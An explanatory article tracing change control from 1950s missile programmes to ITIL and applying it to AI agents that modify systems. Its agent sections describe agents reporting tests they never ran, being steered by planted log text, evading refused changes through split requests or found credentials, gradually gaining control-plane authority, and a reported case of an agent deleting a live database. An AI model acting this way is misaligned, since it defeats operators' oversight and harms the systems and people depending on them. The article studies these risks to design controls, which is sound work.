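# Change control and configuration management as a template for supervising autonomous agents

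## Configuration management and the path of one change

Configuration management is the engineering practice of recording what a system consists of, approving changes before anyone makes them, and tracking what remains undone. Aerospace engineers developed it in the 1950s, and software and IT teams now use versions of it. Its basic document is the change request, a written proposal that gives the reason for a change, its expected effects and a plan for undoing it. Before the request is approved or rejected, someone carries out an impact analysis to work out what else the change will affect. People could also use the practice to supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. Some agents now alter software, infrastructure and data that people depend on.

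### Origins in the missile programmes

In the late 1950s the US Air Force was rushing to build intercontinental ballistic missiles, and the missiles often failed. The first series of Atlas test flights, which began in mid-1957, produced three successes and five failures (Johnson 2002, *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*). Three years later the Air Force was telling Congress that its missiles were nearly 80 per cent reliable, but a colonel inside the programme put the true figure at 56 per cent.

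Leaks, bad wiring and faulty electronic parts caused many of the failures, but engineers also traced some to missiles that did not match their drawings. In the rush to fix problems, launch crews, contractors and Air Force staff had modified the hardware on the pad without recording the changes, so nobody knew exactly how each of these missiles was configured. A failed test of such a missile was poor evidence about the design because the missile differed slightly from it.

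The parts also depended on one another to an unusual degree. Air Force / Space Digest (1964) gave the example of a turbopump, which feeds propellant to a rocket engine. If it vibrated more than its specification allowed, engineers might have to redesign the engine, the structure, the auxiliary systems and even the nuclear warhead. Johnson gives a simpler example. If an engineer raises the voltage of a power supply from 5 volts to 7, every component that draws on it has to change as well.

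Air Force officers and engineers at Space Technology Laboratories, the service's technical adviser on missiles, responded with a procedure they called configuration control, which tied every change in the design to a change in the hardware. They borrowed heavily from Boeing, which assembled and tested the Minuteman missile. Boeing already numbered each deliverable item, processed changes through a fixed system and kept integrated records. It also had a change board, where every affected department reviewed a proposed change and committed the resources to carry it out. The Minuteman program adopted the procedure in the autumn of 1959. Its managers soon required engineers to estimate the cost of any change they wanted and its effect on the schedule, and rejected requests that came without the figures. In Johnson's account, this requirement turned configuration control into configuration management,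 because managers and contract officials could now use it as well as engineers.

The Air Force wrote the procedure into a manual, AFSCM 375-1, in 1962 and revised it in 1964. NASA issued its own manual for the Apollo programme in 1964, the Army followed in 1965 and the Navy in 1967, according to the chronology in *Engineering and Technology Management Tools and Applications*. In 1992 the Department of Defense combined its rules into a single military standard, MIL-STD-973, *Configuration Management*, which it cancelled in 2000 in favour of an industry standard.

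IT service management, the discipline of running computer services for an organisation, uses a similar procedure. Its best-known body of guidance is ITIL, which has a very broad notion of a change. Atlassian's *ITSM for high-velocity teams*, a software vendor's guide, defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service, directly or indirectly.

### The four functions

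The 1992 standard divides the work into configuration identification, configuration control, status accounting and configuration audit. (Some later schemes count planning as a fifth.)

Identification means deciding which parts of a system need separate control, giving each a unique name and version, and stating what each is supposed to be. Each such part is called a configuration item and may be a pump, a program or a file of settings. A baseline is the approved and recorded state of an item or a whole system at a given moment, and people judge later changes against it. SEBoK's *Configuration Management*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, adds that a baseline can generally change only through a formal procedure. A system usually acquires several baselines as it matures. AFSCM 375-1 had three, which recorded roughly what the system had to do, what each part had to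 do, and what the finished product consisted of.

Deciding how finely to divide a system takes judgement, and early users sometimes got it wrong. *AFSCM 375-1 in Retrospect* (Bashaw and Gardella, 1967) describes an Air Force electronics project that began with 115 separate items, down to individual "black boxes". Each needed its own specification, and most needed two design reviews and an inspection of the first unit. The paperwork overwhelmed a small project office until the staff began treating a group of boxes as one item.

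Configuration control is the route a proposed change must take. A change board approves, refuses or defers each change. Defence projects call it a configuration control board, and IT departments call it a change advisory board. Under NASA's systems engineering handbook, the board's chair has authority over the whole programme, and each member must be able to make commitments on behalf of the team they represent. Under the 1992 standard, the board formally only made recommendations, and a contractor could normally make a major change only after the government had authorised it under the contract.

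That arrangement is an example of separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not approve it. A related NASA rule requires each software project to name, for every level of control, who may authorise changes and who may make them. A project could still give both roles to the same person, but naming them makes that easy to see.

A waiver is recorded permission, from the people responsible for a system, to use it even though it fails to meet a requirement. The 1992 standard used "waiver" only for items already made. It called permission given in advance a "deviation", which had to cover a specific number of units or a specified period. Neither changes the baseline, so the requirement still applies.

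Status accounting is the running record of the approved configuration and of which changes are pending, approved or applied. *The Development of a Configuration Management Approach for the Operational Phase* (Genet and Leonard, 1972), a thesis by two naval officers, calls it a bookkeeping process. The record should let a user find out where a given unit is installed, its serial number and which modifications it has received. The 1992 standard also required the record to follow each proposed change from start to finish and to trace every change back to the original baseline. The same record is the natural place for open items, which are known defects, actions or questions that somebody has recorded or deferred but nobody has resolved.

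A configuration audit checks that the real system matches its records. The defence standard split it into a functional audit, which tests whether an item performs as specified, and a physical audit, which compares the item as built with its technical documents. A physical audit of an early Atlas on its pad would have found the undocumented modifications.

### One change, from request to record

Suppose a hospital keeps its appointments in PostgreSQL, a database program. On Monday mornings some receptionists get an error, because the database accepts at most 100 connections at a time and all of them are in use. An engineer wants to raise the limit to 300, which means changing one number in a settings file.

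She begins with a change request that lists the configuration item and its present version, the old and new values, the reason for the change, and the effects she expects. It also describes the rollback, which would return the system to its previous state by restoring the old number and restarting the database. The form that defence contractors used to put forward early ideas for changes also had entries for two things that are easy to leave out, what would happen if nobody made the change and what the alternatives were. Here, one alternative is a small intermediary program that could let many receptionists share a few connections.

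Classification comes next and determines how much scrutiny the request gets. Under the 1992 standard, a change was Class I and needed the government's approval if it affected such things as safety, fit with other items, operator training, manuals, cost or delivery dates. Everything else was Class II, where the government usually checked only that the class was right. That check mattered because the contractor did the classifying, and a misclassified change could escape review altogether. The engineer's one-number edit looks like a minor change.

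Impact analysis shows that raising the connection limit has wider effects. The new limit takes effect only after a restart, which will disconnect everybody, and three hundred connections need more memory than one hundred. The hospital also runs a standby, a second copy of the database that staff can read from and that takes over if the main one fails. PostgreSQL requires the standby's limit to be at least as high as the main database's. If the engineer raises only the main one, the standby stops applying new data, and the hospital may not notice until the main database fails. So her request has to cover both machines, with the standby changed first. Under the Department of Defense standard, when a change in one item forced changes in others under the same contractor, the proposal had to contain all of them.

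The board can now approve the request, refuse it or defer it. It should give reasons for a refusal; defence contractors were entitled to them in writing within 30 days. In this case the board approves the change for Sunday night, provided somebody first confirms there is enough memory.

On Sunday the engineer changes the standby, restarts it, and then does the same to the main database. To verify the change, she first checks that it went in as approved, with both machines using the new value and the standby keeping up. On Monday morning she checks whether the errors have stopped. If the change had caused an incident or she had been forced to undo it, it would have counted towards the hospital's change fail rate, the share of changes with either outcome.

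The last step is to update the record so that it lists 300 as the approved limit on both machines and links to the request that gives the reason. Other documents may need correcting too, such as the instructions for rebuilding the database after a disaster, which still give the old number. The Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2001), the handbook that followed the cancelled standard, includes updating and verifying every affected item and document in implementing a change, so the engineer still has work to do after the database restarts.

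### What a deferral should leave behind

Work can be left undone at almost any point in this sequence. The board might postpone the request until after the winter, when the clinics are quieter. During the impact analysis, the engineer might discover that the database probably runs out of connections because a billing program never closes the ones it opens, but another team has to fix that program and has no time before spring. Or a third copy of the database, at another site, might be out of service on Sunday night and miss the new setting.

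Each of these is an open item that is easy to lose because the errors have stopped and nobody is complaining. The 1992 standard required a contractor to write a report on each defect in software or documents already under its internal control, describing the correction needed and what had been done about it. The contractor then had to track the defect to a resolution and keep the record for the life of the contract.

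A usable entry for the billing program would list the program and its version, the fault, who agreed to postpone the repair, and why. It would include the name of one person who now owns the problem and a date or event on which somebody must review it. It would also note that the hospital is relying on the higher connection limit in the meantime. That limit only delays the failure, because a program that never closes its connections will eventually use up 300 as it used up 100. Finally, the entry would include the evidence needed to close the item, so that a later reader does not assume the fault was repaired because Mondays have been trouble-free.

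If the hospital's rules require all copies of the database to have the same settings, running the third copy with the old limit needs a waiver, preferably one with an end date. The waiver does not change the baseline, so a colleague who checks only the baseline will believe that all three copies are set to 300. The status record therefore has to show the exception next to the rule.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

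Few organisations could send every change through a board, so ITIL sorts changes into three classes. A standard change is a routine, low-risk type that the organisation has approved once, in advance. Splunk's *Change Management for IT*, another vendor's guide, gives the example of a minor update to users' operating systems. At the hospital, it might be creating a login for a new receptionist. The organisation assessed this type of change when approving it, so nobody has to reassess each instance as long as the person making the change follows the documented steps. Atlassian recommends such changes as candidates for automation.

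A normal change carries enough risk, or enough uncertainty about the risk, to need its own assessment and authorisation. The new connection limit is a normal change. In ITIL, the person or group who may authorise a given change is called the change authority, and this need not be a full board. A shared change schedule helps prevent conflicts, such as two teams restarting connected systems on the same night.

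An emergency change is an urgent change that people make under a shortened procedure and document afterwards. If the database had run out of connections at ten on a Monday morning and locked out every clinic, the engineer might have raised the limit at once with the consent of the manager on call. ITIL allows a reduced assessment in such cases, according to the unofficial guide ITIL v5 Compass, which lists the same three classes of change under the framework's newest version.

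The defence standard was more exact about what had to follow. It reserved emergency priority for threats to national security, for hazards that could kill or seriously injure people or cause extensive damage to equipment, and for software halts that stopped a mission. The target for deciding on an emergency change was 48 hours, against 30 days for an urgent change and 90 for a routine one. A contractor could raise the matter by telephone but had to confirm it in writing within 24 hours and normally send the full proposal within 30 days. The contractor could act before approval only if a system turned out not to work during installation or checkout, in which case it could usually repair that unit at that location immediately. It still had to notify the government within 48 hours of finding the change necessary, file the formal request within 30 days, and bear the risk of rejection.

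### Agents that change systems

An AI agent could carry out the hospital's entire change by itself. If told that receptionists are getting errors, it might read the database's logs, find the limit, edit the settings file, restart the database and report that the problem is solved, all within a few minutes. It does this through tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's control interface, with whatever permissions somebody has given it. Agents that write software often stop one step earlier and open a pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before anyone merges it into the main version. The edit has the same effects whether a person or an agent makes it, so if the agent overlooks the standby, the standby still falls behind. The hospital also needs to know the same things afterwards: which item changed and from what baseline, who allowed it, what else it affected,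 how to reverse it, and whether the agent noticed the faulty billing program and left it alone.

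## How the procedure would apply to agents that modify systems

If the hospital let an agent look after its appointments database, it would have to control changes to both the database, with everything that depends on it, and the agent's configuration. That configuration consists of the AI model the agent runs on, its written instructions, the tools it can call, its permissions, and any notes it keeps from one task to the next. A bad change to either the database or the configuration can take the appointments system down. Suppose someone tidies the agent's instructions on Thursday and deletes a line that forbids restarts during clinic hours. Nothing will appear in the database's change records, but the agent may now restart the database on a Friday morning.

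### Controlling the agent's own configuration

Each part of an agent's configuration can be a configuration item with a version number, but two parts are awkward to manage this way. The model usually belongs to an outside company that may replace it on its own schedule, so the hospital should ask for a fixed version where the supplier offers one and treat any replacement as a change. The agent's notes are harder, because the agent alters them as it works and could not keep working if every note needed approval. One compromise is to let the agent record facts freely but store its instructions and permissions where it cannot edit them. The hospital would also save a copy of the notes with every change the agent makes to a system, so that an investigator could later see what information the agent had.

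Few developers seem to manage agents this way. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 10,008 public code repositories and found 6,145 files that configure coding agents. Developers had never revised 58 per cent of these files. This is partly because the files were new, with a median age of four months, but developers also revised them less often per month than they revised the scripts that run automated builds. Fewer than 1 per cent of the agent files declared what the agent was permitted to do, against a third of the build scripts, although that comparison rests on only 31 agent files and a search method that Madatha calls fragile. About a tenth of the configuration files in the sample, including build scripts, were exact copies of files in other repositories. If one of those files has a fault, there is no record of where the copies are.

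In *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements*, Amazon Web Services recommends rating each change to an agent on two scales to decide how much scrutiny it needs. The technical scale distinguishes edits to the instructions, new tools, new models and changes of architecture. The business scale runs from no impact, through minor adjustments and significant changes in how the business works, to anything that affects compliance. Together, the two ratings determine who must approve the change, how much documentation it needs and how thoroughly to test it. For example, a small rewording with no business impact goes through quickly, while a new tool with compliance implications gets the full review.

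AWS leaves each organisation to fill in the matrix, and the result depends on somebody judging the business impact correctly beforehand, which is difficult when the item is a page of ordinary prose. The deleted line about restarts would have looked like a small rewording. One check in Madatha's software can also underrate a small edit. It compares an agent's instructions with the last reviewed version by dividing the number of distinct words the two share by the number that appear in either. Adding one new word to instructions that contain 100 different words gives 100/101, or 0.99, which the software rates as low risk even if the new word is "not". The hospital would learn more by running the agent on a fixed set of test tasks before and after every edit, however small.

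An agent can also become outdated when the hospital changes its rules, even if nobody has modified the agent. AWS therefore suggests checking periodically, perhaps every quarter, that agents still match current policies and processes. It also warns against procedures so burdensome that teams bypass them for urgent changes.

### The agent's change request

The agent's request can have much the same fields as the engineer's, but the hospital has to decide which of them the agent may fill in. Some facts are better taken directly from the systems concerned. For the change to the connection limit, the request might look like this:

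| Field | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The agent, the versions of its model, instructions and permissions, and the person who gave it the task | Control software |
| Items and baseline | The settings files on both machines, with a fingerprint of their present contents | Control software |
| Change | The exact edit from 100 to 300 and the restart commands, standby first | Agent |
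| Reason | Receptionists' errors on Monday mornings, with the log entries | Agent |
| Expected effects | Disconnection during the restart; more memory in use | Agent, checked against records of what depends on the database |
| Test of success | Both machines report 300, the standby keeps up, no errors on Monday | Agent proposes, approver confirms |
| Rollback | Restore the old files and restart, main database first | Agent, after a trial on a copy |
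| Validity | Sunday, 10 p.m. to midnight | Approver |
| Left undone | The billing program never closes its connections; the third copy is out of service | Agent reports, a named person takes ownership |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anything in the file changes. It lets the control software cancel the approval if somebody else edits the settings between Wednesday's decision and Sunday's work.

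Software should decide the class of the change from the items it touches. An agent that could label its own work "standard" could avoid review by mislabelling it, as could the defence contractors who classified their own changes. For a normal change, the approver should be a person with authority over the database who did not give the agent the task. A second agent could help by checking for faults first, but if it runs on the same model it may miss the same faults, so its agreement is weak evidence. Approval covers only that exact edit, so the agent has to ask again if it later finds a better one.

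The agent needs only permission to read until its change is approved. The control software then issues a temporary credential, which might allow the agent to write to two files and restart two machines during two hours on Sunday night, and nothing else. A stricter arrangement gives the agent no credential and has ordinary software apply the approved edit. The agent then cannot improvise if something unexpected happens during the work, but in a hospital an unexpected event is probably a good reason to stop.

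After the change, separate software should compare both machines with the approved request and run the agreed tests, because the agent's report of success is weak evidence. If a test fails, the same software can start the rollback without waiting for the agent to decide whether the failure matters. Some actions cannot be rolled back, such as sending a letter to 4,000 patients or deleting data that has no backup. A request for such an action should state that it is irreversible and go to a person, however small the change looks.

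The last field needs the most care, because an agent may retain nothing from a task after it ends. If the agent mentions the faulty billing program only in its closing message, the information may be lost with the conversation. The entry should go into the hospital's own register of open items, where the deferral lapses on its review date unless somebody renews it and gives a reason. The lapse has to have a consequence, or people will learn to ignore the date. The control software might block any further increase in the connection limit until somebody has dealt with the billing program. Temporary permissions are easier to enforce, since an expired credential stops working.

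### Published designs

Software teams commonly build, test and release programs through a pipeline, a series of automated steps that starts whenever somebody changes the code. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, distinguish two kinds of authority that an agent might have over the pipeline. Data-plane authority covers work within a single run, such as writing a patch or repeating a failed test. Control-plane authority covers the pipeline's rules, including its configuration, approval gates and thresholds for rolling back a release.

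An agent that repairs a broken test affects one release, but one that removes the requirement to pass the test affects every later release and may also have loosened the limits on itself. The two objects of control overlap in the control plane because an agent's permissions and approval rules are often files in the same systems that it works on. An agent's routine work should never extend to those files.

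Barnes and colleagues found no research prototype or commercial product that let an agent change the control plane without human approval. The typical tool watches for a failed build, writes a repair and opens a pull request. Their survey was not systematic and relied partly on vendors' documentation. It also describes what the products are designed to do, and a customer can give an agent broader permissions than its designers intended.

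The main worry is that an agent's authority will grow gradually. A team lets an agent write patches, then edit the pipeline's workflow files, then adjust the thresholds for releasing software. Each step seems reasonable, but the agent may end up controlling releases without anyone having decided that it should. Baselines offer some protection. If the team treats every extension of authority as a change to the agent's configuration, someone can compare today's permissions with last year's baseline and ask whether anyone would have approved the whole difference at once.

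Madatha has written working software for much of this procedure. It wraps existing coding agents in conventional code that does all the checking by fixed rules, because in Madatha's view one unpredictable component cannot be trusted to control another. When a developer installs an agent, the software computes a fingerprint of the agent's definition and stops if it differs from the approved one. Each agent belongs to one of five permission tiers, and the lowest can only read. Work passes through phases such as specification, design, implementation and review. A phase cannot begin until the previous one has ended, and it cannot end until the software has a record of the required reviews and a clean security scan. An agent gets three attempts to fix its own errors before it must turn to a human. If a human reviewer rejects the work, the software logs the reviewer's identity and the time, and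 returns the work to the start of the phase under review.

Madatha planted 45 violations, such as altered definitions and forbidden commands, and the software caught all of them. Madatha acknowledges that this shows only that each check catches the kind of violation it was written for. There is no evidence yet on whether teams that use the software have fewer incidents.

The design also has gaps. The agent itself has to record which requirement each edited file serves, which Madatha calls "an honor-system component". A later check flags any changed file that the agent failed to list, but only after the edit has been made. Some of the coding tools that the software runs on, including Codex and Windsurf, did little or nothing to enforce the declared permissions while the agent was running. The published routine for checking the log tests each line separately, so it would detect an altered entry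 but apparently not a deleted one.

Official guidance on agents is less advanced. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which includes a family of controls on configuration management. In August 2025, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced a proposed set of overlays that would adapt the catalogue to particular uses of AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. Both agent overlays were still only proposals as of 20 October 2026, according to the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The only documents listed there were the concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. (The page's title follows a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place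 of "artificial intelligence".) NIST staff have also started a series of articles on how to identify and authorise agents, the second of which is Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

### Approval in advance: the FDA's change control plans

Medical regulators have more experience of approving changes before anyone knows exactly what they will be. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally assesses a medical device once and expects it to stay much the same afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that this does not suit devices whose makers intend to keep retraining them, because a maker would normally have to apply again for each significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker include future changes in the original application.

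Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the maker intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce those changes, including the results they must achieve. The impact assessment covers the changes' benefits and risks and how the maker will reduce the risks. The agency kept all three parts in the version it issued in August 2025.

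One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care program that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its ability to detect instability stays within a fixed margin of the original's. If the retrained version passes, the maker can release it, update the labelling, inform users and record the change without a new application. But if the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, the maker cannot claim this as a use of the device without applying again, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

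A change must also follow the agreed method, even if the result is good. In another example, the maker of ventilator software carries out retraining that its plan allows but has to test the new version against a reference standard other than the one in the protocol, so it too needs a new application. Deviating from the plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law.

The maker of Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose a lung disease, updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same statistical targets for overall accuracy as the old one. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets, and the maker had to check that the update did no worse for particular groups of patients.

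Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them in 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Other counts are higher: *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives 28 plans among 168 devices for 2024 alone, and the consultancy Innolitics gives 30 among 295 for 2025. Those two counts add up to more than Dabek's total for three years, so the researchers cannot all have been counting the same thing, but every figure is below a fifth. Dabek and colleagues think that manufacturers face some barrier nobody has yet identified. The barrier may be the difficulty of describing future changes precisely enough.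 The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes defined in advance, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* criticises the law for not specifying how much detail it requires.

The FDA's plans govern changes to an AI model, but the same form would suit changes that an agent makes to other systems. A standard change in ITIL fixes the steps, while an FDA plan fixes the permitted kinds of change and the tests that the result must pass, which leaves an agent more room to work out a solution. The hospital might let its agent raise the connection limit to as much as 400 outside clinic hours if a trial on a copy of the database shows enough spare memory. A limit of 450 would need a new request, as would repairing even an obvious fault in the billing program. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise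 says that a plan for a medical device does not give blanket permission for the system to learn by itself or for its maker to replace the model at will.

### When a human review is worth its cost

Someone still has to decide which changes a person should look at. Let p be the chance that a change is harmful, L the loss if it is, d the share of harmful changes that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review, including the delay. Without review, the expected loss from a change is p × L. With review, it is p × L × (1 − d), plus the cost c. Review therefore pays when

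p × L × d > c.

Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewing an agent's change costs $60 and catches 40 per cent of harmful changes. If a routine change has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing $50,000 of damage, review is worth 0.002 × $50,000 × 0.4 = $40, which is less than it costs. If a change to the main patient database has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $5 million loss, review is worth 0.001 × $5 million × 0.4 = $2,000. Reviewing the database change would cover its cost even if the reviewer caught only 1.2 per cent of harmful changes.

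The number of changes also matters. If agents make 400 changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes nearly 67 hours, which is more than eight people can do in eight hours each without a break. If only 20 of the 400 need review, one person can review them in three hours and 20 minutes.

Reviewing everything could even increase losses, because tired reviewers catch less. If the extra load cut the share of harmful changes they caught from 40 to 20 per cent, each review of an expensive change would be worth $1,000 less, or $20,000 a day over the 20 expensive changes. An organisation cannot tell from a high approval rate whether this has happened, since a careful reviewer of good requests and a careless reviewer of bad ones may both approve nearly everything. It can estimate the share of harmful changes caught by planting some harmful requests and counting how many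 the reviewers stop.

The chance of harm, p, is also hard to know. When an agent has made n similar changes without causing harm, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on p at about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. In the example, review of the routine change stops being worthwhile once p is below 0.3 per cent, which takes about 1,000 harmless changes to show. The threshold for the database change is 0.003 per cent, which takes about 100,000. An agent making 400 changes a day could reach the first number in two and a half days and the second in 250. Strictly, the count should also restart whenever somebody replaces the model or rewrites the instructions, because the old record describes a different agent. A clean record can therefore justify dropping review fairly soon for changes that would do little harm if they went wrong, but it will hardly ever be long enough for those that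 would do the most.

In the formula, c should include the loss when reviewers refuse good changes, as they sometimes do. Automated tests catch some harmful changes before a person sees them, so d should cover only the additional ones the reviewer catches. A more serious problem is that the formula treats every change separately, whereas many copies of one agent may make the same mistake on the same day. The total loss can then be far larger than the loss from any single change. Limiting how many systems an agent can change at once, and pausing to check the first few, protects against this better than reading each request more closely.

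### Where agents differ from human engineers

Change control was developed for people, and some of its assumptions may not hold for agents. A board could generally assume that an engineer who wrote "tested on a copy" had tested the change on a copy, but an agent may report a test that it never ran. The agent may also have been misled, since Barnes and colleagues point out that an attacker could plant text in log messages or error reports to steer what an agent does. The control software therefore fills in part of the request and runs the tests itself, so that the procedure relies on the agent's word as little as possible. A change could still pass every test and contain a subtle flaw. Barnes and colleagues think reviewers may trust an agent's work more than they should, and a neatly completed form could make that worse.

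Human engineers also work slowly enough for a board to keep track of them. An impact analysis describes a system as it stood on a particular day, and a few other changes in the same week are easy to check for conflicts. With 400 changes in a day, there are 79,800 pairs to check. Software can handle many of these conflicts by cancelling an approval when anything named in its impact analysis has since changed, and by letting only one agent at a time work on connected items. The hospital can also limit the number of changes per day. That gives up some of the speed that people use agents for, but the hospital can raise the limit as the checks improve.

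Standard changes are based on the expectation that the same steps will give the same result. An agent given the same task twice may do it differently each time, even if nobody has changed its configuration. If the steps matter, the agent can write a script once, a person can approve it, and ordinary software can run it from then on. If only the result matters, a plan like the FDA's can set limits on it. Neither approach works well for an unfamiliar fault in the middle of the night, when nobody has approved anything in advance and an agent's ability to improvise would be most useful. The emergency procedure seems the right model for such faults, with a human on call who consents to each step.

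The procedure also has to specify who answers for a change. An engineer can explain a decision, learn from it and lose a job over it, and members of NASA's boards commit their own teams to the work. Giving every agent a named human owner, the usual answer, does not achieve much by itself, because the owner of an agent that makes 400 changes in an eight-hour day would have to answer for a new one every 72 seconds. It is fairer to hold the owner responsible for what a person can decide, such as the agent's permissions, the limits in its advance approvals and the open items it has reported. Responsibility also has to be clear during an incident. Barnes and colleagues note that uncertainty over whether the agent or the engineer on call is in charge can delay the repair or lead the two to work against each other. The hospital could settle this by letting the engineer suspend the agent's credentials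 with one command.

Change control's most important assumption for safety is that a refused change will not be made. An engineer may appeal a refusal but will rarely make the change anyway. An agent may keep pursuing its goal by splitting the change into smaller pieces, using a credential it finds in a file, or reaching the same result through another system. In 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database although its user had told it to make no changes. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, uses the term "control incident" for such events, in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The guidance is voluntary and meant mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, though it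 says it may also apply to those who deploy them.

A refusal therefore has to be enforced through the agent's permissions as well as its instructions. If the agent never had permission to write to the database, it still has none after the board refuses the request. The control software should also keep refused requests and check whether new ones affect the same items, since an agent can easily reword its reasons. Madatha's software treats a rejection as an instruction to redo the work, and resets the count of attempts when the work re-enters a phase. That suits code that needs improvement, but when the board does not want the change at all, the software should close the task and notify the person who set it.

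## Impact analysis: how well people and tools predict what a change will affect

A change board can judge only the effects it knows about. If the hospital's engineer had overlooked the standby, the board would probably have approved her request anyway. The review threshold has the same weakness, because it depends on an estimate of the harm made before the change.

*Impact Analysis*, a textbook chapter by Jönsson and Lindvall, distinguishes the estimated impact set, which is everything the analyst expects a change to affect, from the actual impact set, which is everything it did affect. Recall is the share of the actual set that the analyst predicted, and precision is the share of the estimated set that the change affected. If an analyst lists four items, three of them correctly, and the change affects six, precision is 75 per cent and recall is 50 per cent. Low recall is usually the more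 serious fault in change control, because checking an unaffected item takes a few minutes, whereas a missed item may cause an outage.

### Following recorded dependencies

The most direct method is to record what depends on what and follow the links from the item that will change. Software can extract some links from source code, such as which function calls which, but people have to record others, such as which component meets which requirement. At the hospital, one link would lead from the main database's settings to the standby's, and another from there to the plan for handling a failure of the main machine.

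If the analyst follows every link to its end, the list can become too long to be useful. Jönsson and Lindvall give an example with only six items in which each eventually affects all the others. The analyst can stop after a fixed number of steps, but may then miss an important effect further away. Another option is to follow only the kinds of link along which a change is likely to spread.

*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) applies the second remedy to the configuration of AI agents. Each agent, prompt, tool, model and workflow is a configuration item, and the type of link between two items determines whether and how the impact of a change passes between them. A "blocking" link passes on the impact and may suspend use of the dependent item until someone reassesses it. A "warning" link passes on the impact and flags it for attention. An "informational" link only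 records that the dependency exists.

Every item has one of three impact levels, in the order None < Local < Propagated. Local means that somebody changed the item itself, and Propagated means that a change reached it from something it depends on. The software starts with the directly changed items at Local and everything else at None. It then applies one rule to every item v, over and over:

new level of v = the highest of v's starting level and f(level of u), for every item u that v depends on.

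The function f describes what a link passes on. Quessadda-Vial lets each organisation choose f, provided that a higher input level never gives a lower output level and that None always gives None. For a link that passes on every impact, a natural choice is f(Local) = f(Propagated) = Propagated.

Suppose the hospital's workflow for handling database alerts uses an agent, the agent uses a prompt containing its instructions, and somebody deletes the prompt's line about restarts. The levels then develop as follows:

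| | Prompt | Agent | Workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Local | None | None |
| Round 1 | Local | Propagated | None |
| Round 2 | Local | Propagated | Propagated |
| Round 3 | Local | Propagated | Propagated |

Round 3 changes nothing, so the software stops. Mathematicians call this result a fixed point because applying the rule again does not change it. The process always reaches one because levels never fall and each item can rise at most twice.

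There may be several fixed points. Suppose two other agents depend on each other and nobody has changed either one. The rule is satisfied if both are at None, but also if both are at Propagated, because each then accounts for the other's level. The algorithm finds the least fixed point, the one with the lowest levels consistent with the starting ones, so it leaves both agents at None. The least fixed point is unique, and the software reaches it whatever order it checks the items in.

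Propagated means only that somebody should reassess the item before trusting it. None of the levels measures severity. If the engineer had edited both the prompt and the agent's own settings, the agent would have started at Local and ended at Propagated, so a reader of the final levels could not tell that she had edited the agent's settings. The hospital would need to keep the starting levels too.

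Quessadda-Vial tested the algorithm on small configurations built in three common programming frameworks for agents. In a configuration of 11 items and 13 links, narrow changes reached two items and a change of model reached five in all three frameworks. Quessadda-Vial also built a separate configuration of 13 items and 18 links to include indirect dependencies. Checking only direct dependencies found six of the nine affected items, while the full algorithm found all nine. The test seems to have counted an item as affected if the recorded links led to it, so the result shows the value of following indirect links but not how often the links match what really breaks.

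The evaluation included no industrial system with thousands of items, and Quessadda-Vial wrote the model, the software and the test scenarios. The model also leaves out how agents' long-term memory is managed, so an agent's notes might influence its work without appearing among the links. In one framework, CrewAI, the software could not read some links from the configuration because CrewAI determines them only while the agents are running, so somebody had to declare them separately.

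### Predictions by professional developers

People who know a system well can predict effects that no record contains, but they tend to predict too few. In *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change*, Lindvall and Sandahl (1998) followed an industrial software project for four years. Before each of two releases, the developers predicted, as part of their normal work, which parts of the program they would need to change to meet new requirements. The researchers compared these predictions with the changes the developers eventually made.

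Jönsson and Lindvall give figures from this work at the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson. The developers predicted changes to 30 of the program's 136 classes (units of code) and eventually changed 94, including all 30. Their precision was therefore 100 per cent and their recall 32 per cent. Counting the classes they correctly expected to leave alone, they were right about 53 per cent of the classes. Somebody who guessed that every class would change would have been right about 69 per cent, but that guess would not have helped with planning.

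For individual requirements, the developers changed up to seven times as many classes as they had predicted. Ericsson had used the predictions to estimate costs and choose which requirements to implement, and some requirements that looked small turned out to be large. Part of the gap may reflect changes of plan, because the developers did not have to carry out each change as they had first proposed. Lindvall and Sandahl also found that the developers did not know how well they predicted, so a change board would have learned little by asking them how confident they felt.

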